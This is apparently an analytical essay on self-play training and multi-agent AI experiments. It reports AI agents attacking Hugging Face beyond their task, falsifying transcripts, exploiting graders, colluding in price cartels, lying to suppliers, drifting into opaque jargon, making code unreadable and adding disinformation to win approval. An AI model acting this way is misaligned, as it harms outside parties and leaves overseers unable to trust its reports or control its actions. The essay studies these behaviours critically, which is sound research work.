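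Poker players are taught similar habits. Liu and colleagues think these habits transferred from the games to maths, which is plausible, but people also use cases and averages in maths without having played poker. Sorting text into named habits can miss habits that nobody has named, as can probing a chess network for named concepts. People also worked out perfect play for noughts and crosses and Kuhn poker long ago, which leaves little room for a strategy that would surprise an expert. The tests outside the training games covered academic questions and other games, so they don't show whether a model that learns to bluff becomes less honest elsewhere.

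### One model sets the problems and solves them

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the opponent with a problem-setter. The model writes a short Python program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The same model then has to predict the output from the program and input, or find an input that makes the program produce a given output. In a third kind of task, it has to write a program that fits several examples. The computer checks every answer, so nobody has to supply problems or solutions.

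The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The setter's reward depends on the share of attempts, *s*, that succeed:

0 if *s* is 0 or 1, and 1 − *s* otherwise

The setter gets a reward of 0.75 for a problem that the solver gets right one time in four, and no reward for one that the solver always or never gets right. This should lead the setter to pose problems at the edge of the solver's ability, and to make them harder as the solver improves.

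This loop started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and raised a Qwen coding model's average maths score from 23.9 to 39.1 and its coding score from 56.6 to 61.6. The term "absolute zero" describes only this stage of training, since the model had already learned from much human text and code.

Competing against a setter that was learning to make problems harder seems to have contributed little. In a comparison with a related model, Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and left the setter to follow its instructions. The average score was 45.4, compared with 46.8 when they trained both. Most of the benefit came from solving checkable problems.

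The methods were familiar too. When the model had to find an input, it tried some numbers, checked the result and tried others. When it wrote programs, it often put a step-by-step plan in the comments.

A Llama model trained this way, however, wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", and added that this was "for the brains behind the future". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment". They saw several worrying passages from this model and conclude that such training still needs human oversight, even if people don't have to write the problems.

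The passage is weak evidence of an alien goal. The training rewards a setter for problems that its solver usually fails, so "outsmart" fairly describes the setter's job. The contempt for less intelligent humans sounds like a science fiction villain, which the persona selection model would lead us to expect. The passage could still be a bad sign, because a model that plays a villain may also act like one. To find out whether self-play caused such passages, researchers could count them before and after training, and compare the counts with those from a copy trained on problems written by people.

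### Winning by making code unreadable

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to real software in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, first released in December 2025. They argue that someone who used only a Python interpreter could learn everything about Python but not the experience stored in real programs. Their model therefore starts with a working codebase. In one role, it creates a bug by removing code or undoing old changes, then weakens the tests that would reveal the bug. In the other role, it receives the damaged code and the original requirements of those tests, and has to repair the program.

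If the bug passes a set of automatic checks, the bug-maker receives

−0.8 if *s* is 0 or 1, and 1 − 1.8*s* otherwise

where *s* is again the share of successful attempts. After this training, the model solved 10.4 percentage points more of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points more in SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real software problems. It also did better than a copy trained on problem descriptions and tests that people had prepared. As in Absolute Zero, the rivalry added little. Rewarding the bug-maker for any valid bug worked almost as well as rewarding it for difficult ones.

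Wei and colleagues then consider a bug-maker that has become extremely good at earning its reward. The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games doesn't apply to this contest, because the bug-maker can control how often the solver succeeds without giving it anything useful to learn.

Suppose the solver makes eight attempts, each with probability *p* of success. The bug-maker's expected reward is

1 − 1.8*p* − 1.8(1 − *p*)⁸

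The last term is the penalty for the solver failing all eight times. The reward is highest when *p* is about 0.26 (Wei and colleagues put this value at around 0.2), meaning the solver fixes the bug about a quarter of the time.

The easiest way to get that success rate is to write a test that passes at random a quarter of the time. If the developers forbid random tests, the bug-maker can write one that passes or fails based on the text of the submitted code, which gives the same result every time but is just as arbitrary. If they don't let it change the tests, it can hide a random failure in the program and scramble the entire codebase so that the solver can't find it. The solver then has nothing to gain by trying, and the bug-maker gets its best possible score.

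A bug-maker with fewer options could still find one narrow kind of problem and keep making it harder. For example, if the solver struggles with long multiplication, a problem-setter can add digits whenever the solver improves. The solver would get better at long multiplication but learn very little else.

Wei and colleagues inferred from the rules of the contest that the bug-maker would do best by making its code impossible to understand. They don't report that their model did this, and they point out that even a superintelligent bug-maker might not find such strategies if it didn't know how its training worked. Their reasoning is still a good argument that competition can favour obscurity. The reason for the unreadable code would be easy to understand, though, and people predicted the strategy from the reward before any system had used it.

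In the same paper, Wei and colleagues think a model "would not plausibly stay with" human language under deep self-play, even if it had started from human text. Players could settle on a private code, as the Hanabi agents did, and some codes would be more efficient than English because they only have to cover one game. The paper cites Kottur and colleagues (2017), whose agents communicated effectively in a language unlike ours. It also mentions software teams whose acronyms make no sense to outsiders.

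Wei and colleagues trained for only 150 steps, far too few to test this, though the drift of the negotiating agents and of some models trained on maths is some evidence for it. They recommend keeping self-play fairly shallow, tying it to real code and not relying on it to teach language.

### Customers, voters and followers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win a simulated audience's approval. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. A model wrote two versions of each message. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different biographies, who each chose the version they preferred, and the model was then trained on the more popular one. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of both versions.

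Each draft competes against another draft by the same model, and the audience doesn't learn, so this competition is simpler than self-play. The training produced modest gains. The best trained model beat its untrained version in 56.3% of contests in sales, 54.9% in elections and 57.5% on social media. A rate of 50% would mean no improvement. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

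GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content. These are the percentages it flagged before and after training with the second method:

| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Populism in elections | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
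| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful. But El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which can sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. Qwen's 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media means about 49 posts in 1,024 instead of 17, which is still a clear increase. Its 39.6% rise in misrepresentation means about 13 sales pitches instead of nine, which could easily be chance. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but in the detailed results the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen.

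Competing for approval often made the models less honest, but not always. Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, populism and misrepresentation still rose, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

The models' dishonesty took forms already familiar from salespeople, journalists and campaign managers. One model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when it was at least 78. A statement that had praised a candidate as a defender of the Constitution became an attack on the "radical progressive left". Someone who knew what the models were rewarded for could have guessed the general direction of these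 changes, though probably not that Llama's posts would become more accurate.

A model can show a familiar kind of dishonesty for an unfamiliar reason. A salesman who invents a silicone case usually knows that he is making it up. The model may have learned only that specific details win customers, without representing the claim as false. El and Zou checked the messages but not the network's activity, so they can't distinguish these possibilities. They also checked only the kinds of message the models had trained on, so their results don't show whether the dishonesty would spread to other subjects, as it does in emergent misalignment.

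Part of the problem is that the simulated customers saw the pitches but not the product descriptions. Suppose an honest pitch wins half its contests, an invented detail raises that to 56%, and a buyer rejects any pitch he catches in a lie. If he catches lies with probability *c*, inventing details pays only when

0.56(1 − *c*) > 0.5

which means that *c* has to be below about 11%. In this example, buyers who caught one lie in nine would make honesty the better policy. El and Zou similarly suggest that real users might penalise fabrications because they know things that the pitch doesn't tell them.

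### Training against a checker

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI made catching errors part of the contest, using models from the GPT-4 family and school maths problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, it became more accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions harder to judge.

In their alternative, a large model called the prover writes solutions and a smaller one called the verifier estimates whether each is correct. The prover earns a reward for convincing the verifier of correct solutions in its "helpful" role and of wrong solutions in its "sneaky" role. The two models train in turn. The verifier learns to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones using examples from all earlier rounds, and then the prover learns to do better against the new verifier.

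In the basic version of the game, a helpful prover always gets a higher reward for a correct solution than for a wrong one. Among correct solutions, it gets a higher reward for those that the verifier finds more convincing. A correct solution that the verifier rates as 10% likely to be right therefore gets a higher reward than a wrong one rated as 99% likely. The helpful prover can't gain by making a wrong solution convincing, so its best option is to give a correct solution that a weaker model can confirm.

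Kirchner and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised game in which the prover can be any function from problems to solutions. If the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover gives its best response, the game has a stable outcome exactly when the helpful prover is always right and the verifier accepts its solutions and rejects every wrong one. Real language models don't meet the proof's assumptions, so it explains the design but doesn't guarantee that it will work.

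Over successive rounds, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. This surprised Kirchner and colleagues, because they had trained the prover to convince a small language model, not a person. The prover's solutions were readable, but it was less accurate than a model trained only to be correct, a gap they call a "legibility tax". It was still more accurate than the model they had started with.

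The training also made the sneaky prover's mistakes subtler, and people got worse at spotting them. A developer would presumably release only the helpful version, but the same network plays both roles, depending on its instructions. The method also needs problems with known answers, because without them a convincing mistake could earn the same reward as a correct solution.

A model's solution can be easy to check without showing how the model found it. Kirchner and colleagues make this distinction. A mathematician might find a result by intuition and then write a proof that looks nothing like the original thinking, but the proof is still good evidence for the result. Training against a checker can therefore help people trust an answer without helping them predict what the model will do next.

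### Who gains from being understood

The bug-maker and the helpful prover both train against a model that keeps improving. The bug-maker can do better if the solver can't understand its code, while the helpful prover does better if the verifier can follow its solution. So we can't infer much about whether people will understand a model from the fact that it was trained adversarially. It would help more to know whether the model gets more reward when others understand it, and whether the judge that assigns the reward can detect falsehoods.

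Developers can also be wrong about what they are rewarding. In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) wanted a generator to write answers containing false or unsupported claims, so that a detector could practise finding them. They rewarded the generator when the detector usually failed to flag its answers. The generator learned to give accurate answers, which received the reward intended for deception because the detector rarely flagged them.

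Yang and colleagues then required each answer either to leave out the correct one or to mention something that wasn't in the question or the source document. The generator started giving trivial answers and refusing to answer, which the researchers hadn't expected. These responses weren't false either, and the researchers had to penalize them before the contest produced the lies they wanted.

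## Groups of AI agents observed in 2026

In 2026, people also watched groups of language models interact for days at a time outside training. Agents in simulated towns developed jargon that outsiders struggled to follow, agents taking a security test attacked a real company, and a model running a simulated business formed a price cartel. Nobody had asked for these behaviors, but most of them made sense afterwards.

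### Eight simulated towns

Most tests of AI agents last minutes or hours, but companies may want to run them for weeks or months. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, describe a platform for watching agents over these longer periods. They work for Emergence AI, an enterprise AI startup (Angelo, 2026, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*). The company sells to businesses that use AI agents, so it may benefit if people believe groups of agents need special oversight.

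The company published its second experiment, Emergence World 2, in September. According to La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*, the experiment had eight virtual worlds with the same rules and ten agents in each. Seven of the worlds each used a single model for all their agents: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max or Mistral Medium 3.5. The eighth world mixed models. The agents had access to more than 120 tools, real news and New York's weather. They managed resources, built tools and voted on shared decisions. Most worlds ran for 16 days, but Grok's died out on the fourth day.

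The agents' messages became harder to follow within days. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения*, which draws on the company's full report, says 40% of messages were unclear in Gemini's world, 35% in GPT's and 30% in Claude's. La Nación gives peaks of about 55%, 50% and just over 40% for the same three worlds. DeepSeek's world reached 20%, while Qwen's and Mistral's almost always stayed below 5%.

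Other language models judged whether a technically trained observer could recover each message's general meaning, so the figures don't show that people would fail to understand 40% of Gemini's messages. A person who had followed the conversation from the first day might do better than the rating models, or might overestimate their own understanding. A stricter test would give people the earlier messages and ask them to predict what the agents would do next.

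Many of the phrases had ordinary meanings. Downes (2026), in *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow*, quotes an Anthropic agent on "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". "Cold hands" were independent reviewers, so the paper had presumably improved after three reviews. In GPT's world, "clean null" meant that someone had checked for a signal and found none. The researchers could not work out other phrases, such as "mouthless action-change".

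Agents could use a lot of jargon and still write clearly. Mistral's agents used the phrase "ledger remembers who" almost 5,000 times to warn one another that past actions stay on the record, but their messages were among the clearest in the experiment.

Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) overstates the evidence, at least in its headline. Emergence's chief scientist, Satya Nitta, also told the journal Science that there was clear evidence that the agents were trying to be less transparent than expected, according to Exame's *Agentes de IA passam a se comunicar em 'língua própria'* (2026). But the company notes in its own report that shared jargon alone doesn't show an intention to hide anything.

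### How a group settles on a word

Andrea Baronchelli, who has studied shared vocabularies for twenty years, thinks it was predictable that the agents would develop some jargon, but not which words they would use. Baronchelli (2026) recalls the Naming Game, a model he helped to publish in 2006 in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*. In the model, two agents meet and one proposes a name for an object. If the other agent doesn't know the name, it remembers it. If it does, both forget any other names they had for the object. After many meetings, the whole group can end up using one name, although no agent chose it for the group or could see what the others were doing.

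In 2015, Baronchelli and Damon Centola found the same thing in people. They asked pairs of participants to name a face and paid them when their answers matched. One name spread through the whole group when anyone could be paired with anyone else, but different names could persist in different parts of the network when people met only certain partners. In a later experiment, language models also settled on shared conventions.

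The jargon appeared while the agents were in use, so it differs from the semantic drift that reinforcement learning can cause. The agents could keep a new phrase in their memories and conversations without any change to their neural networks. Repeated contact between the agents is probably enough to explain why they developed jargon at all.

It doesn't explain why Gemini's agents became so much harder to follow than Qwen's. The rules were the same, so the models' training may be responsible, but Emergence ran each world only once, and a second group of Gemini agents might have stayed easy to follow. The ten agents in each world also copied one another's phrases, so they aren't ten independent observations. Grok's early extinction is slightly better evidence of a difference between models, because Angelo reports that a Grok world in the first experiment also died out within four days.

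Downes notes that agents used less jargon when different models took part. Copies of one model presumably make similar associations, so an odd metaphor from one may make sense to the rest, while a mixed group has to be more explicit. This explanation is only a guess based on one world with different models. Researchers could test it with a platform such as GlossoGen, which Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) introduces for studying how communication evolves in groups of agents.

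### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether an AI can exploit specified software flaws. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some of them found a way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

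Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

The motive was much more ordinary. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked, not to steal answers. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks can't be solved in the intended way, which they hadn't planned. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the scorer. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got the answers.

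OpenAI wasn't running that check. As far as the investigators understand, the agents could have passed with the answers they already had. Someone who knew only that the agents were trying to pass the test could have predicted cheating, but probably not an attack on an outside company. Predicting the attack would also have required knowing what the agents wrongly believed about the scorer.

Their cooperation is harder to explain as simple score-seeking. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the results. Recruiting agents pressed those with little left to lose, using arguments such as "NO scoring value loss but oracle saves hundreds". Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. Their reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task and unethical,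 but they thought the research would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. At least one agent called the activity malicious and decided not to take part, according to a passage in the discussion under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a forum copy of the report.

Google DeepMind saw something similar on a smaller scale, among 100 agents working together on 71 open maths problems (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 472*). After the agents had correctly solved 37, one found a flaw in the automatic grader. The others were reluctant to exploit it at first, but competitive pressure led a group of them to do so, and within 27 minutes the grader had marked the remaining 34 as solved. The two cases suggest that agents, whichever company trained them, may spread a cheat quickly if they share a communication channel and can fool the grader.

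### What investigators could learn from the records

Wijk and colleagues had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They could trace messages to the agents that wrote them, reconstruct the order of events and see whether agents knew they were breaking the rules. The investigating team wrote in an archived post in The Code that the reasoning gave them a pretty good overall picture on some important questions.

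The records were less useful for checking exactly what each agent did. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million each, a person reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would need about 30 years to finish them. The investigators therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and one of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent had been plainly deceptive. They found no case of it lying to them but couldn't rule that out. The agents' messages and reasoning were also hard to interpret without a lot of context.

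Some agents had tampered with the record of their actions, leaving false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The entries investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they may have missed subtler ones. The agents said they wanted to fool the scorer, not people. They showed little interest in altering their written reasoning, possibly because OpenAI tries not to train models on it. So the reasoning may have been candid partly because the agents didn't expect it to affect their scores.

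The investigators couldn't establish how training had contributed, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. However, several researchers told them that these models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, and one said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Anyone who knew about the earlier boards could have predicted that isolated agents might try to communicate again. Much of the surprise may therefore have come from missing information about the models' past behaviour, rather than from thinking that people could not understand.

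Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to cheat, and training may have made them persistent and cooperative. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the behaviour. About 95% of the attacking agents used an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated after the incident. The investigators couldn't query it, so they couldn't test whether it would behave differently if the tasks were solvable or there were no message board.

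### Told to do whatever it takes

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench in which a model manages a vending machine business. In February 2026, it tested Claude Opus 4.6 with instructions to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance" (Manthorpe 2026, *Claude Opus 4.6*). Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000 across five runs, while Gemini 3 Pro made just under $5,500.

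When a supplier offered Opus 4.6 a discount, it replied that other distributors were quoting as little as $0.50 for a packet of crisps. Andon Labs says the model invented these quotes, according to Inc. In a competitive version of the test, where several models run vending machines at the same location, Opus 4.6 also organised a cartel with its rivals.

An economist who knew the instructions and the setting could have predicted both the cartel's price-fixing and the betrayal without access to the model's network. As in other repeated games, keeping an agreement can be profitable while the players expect to go on meeting, but breaking it is more profitable on the last day. If two machines share 100 customers for cans that cost them $1 each and both charge $2, each earns $50 that day. If one cuts its price to $1.90, it takes all the customers and earns $90.

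The instructions rewarded profit and mentioned no penalty for dishonesty, at least in the part Manthorpe quotes. He also reports that Opus 4.6 worked out it was in a simulation. The model may have lied the way a person bluffs in a board game, or it may be willing to lie in real business too, and the simulation can't show which.

In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often than earlier Claude models, and had dropped their other deceptive practices. But Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the newer Fable 5 lied to a supplier and, in other business simulations, formed cartels in nine of 12 runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Opus 5 also noted that price-fixing could be illegal but later moved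 towards it.

These differences suggest that the models' training matters as well as their instructions. But each new Claude model differs from the last in many ways, and the rivals in the competitive version also changed. The reasoning effort setting can affect the results too. Opus 4.8 made less money at maximum effort than at a lower setting. Andon Labs suspects that the extra reasoning filled its memory faster, so it had to condense its notes more often and lost more information.

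### One agent or a team

A study by Anthropic and the MATS research programme, which the press reported in November, compared single agents with teams on the same tasks. Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) describes ten business consulting tasks and two software tasks. In all 12, the teams scored higher on the commercial goal and lower on ethics.

In one task, a bank wanted to increase its margins through new loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory lending. It scored 0.1 out of 1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team of agents designed a strategy aimed at people in low-income areas and scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. In tasks like this, refusing the profitable plan lowers an agent's business score and raises its ethics score, so the two scores partly reflect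 the same choice.

The researchers attribute the difference to the division of labour. An agent that only calculates financial projections may never consider whom the loans will harm. Some agents raised ethical concerns, but others ignored their emails or left them out of later conversations. Both problems also occur in human companies. The difference was much smaller with Opus 4.5 than with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, so the effect of working in a team depends on the model.

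UA.News' *Anthropic study points to ethical risks of AI agent teams* describes research from Emory and Stanford universities in which teams of AI agents did worse than their best member, even when the expert was identified. The teams tended to compromise between the expert's answer and everyone else's, and larger teams did worse.

Anthropic had published other experiments on groups in August, in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). In one, researchers gave three copies of a model incompatible jobs on the same software without telling them about one another. 新智元's *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃* (2026) reports that the agents assumed they were being deliberately obstructed, sabotaged one another's work and sometimes locked one another out. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times with each model, and 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

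In another of the August experiments, 45 cooperating agents found 266 software flaws, while agents working separately found 21, according to Huxiu's *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (2026). Comparing these totals can mislead, because the cooperating agents used about four times as many tokens and searched a much wider area. Within the same core files, the two approaches needed about the same number of tokens per flaw.

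### Too many causes at once

The models in the towns, the attack and the vending business were trained differently, and the agents also had different instructions, tools, memories and companions. Any of these differences could have affected their behavior. Nobody ran the same situation with a version of the model trained without the relevant reinforcement learning, so these observations can't show how much strategic training contributed to what the agents did.

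The effect of group size can't be inferred from single agents. Baronchelli describes experiments in which changing the number of language models in a group strengthened a bias, created one that no individual model had, or reversed the individuals' preference. A model that seems honest alone might therefore become less honest in a group of ten copies and more honest in a group of a hundred.

To isolate the effect of strategic training on groups, researchers would need at least four conditions. They could take two copies of a model, train one of them in competitive games, and test each copy alone and in a group with the same instructions and tools. The extra effect of training in groups would be

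(*G*₁ − *G*₀) − (*A*₁ − *A*₀)

where *G* is how often the agents lie in a group, *A* is how often one lies alone, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the competitive training. Suppose the untrained copy lies in 5% of negotiations alone and 10% in a group, and the trained copy lies in 15% and 50%. Training then adds 10 points alone and 40 in a group, so 30 points come from the combination. If researchers saw only the trained group, they would know the 50% figure but not how much of it came from training.

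Each condition would need many runs, since one group can develop a habit that another never does. Testing two versions of the instructions and two of the tools as well would raise the number of conditions to 16. At 20 runs per condition, the experiment would need 320 simulated worlds, compared with the eight in Emergence World 2.
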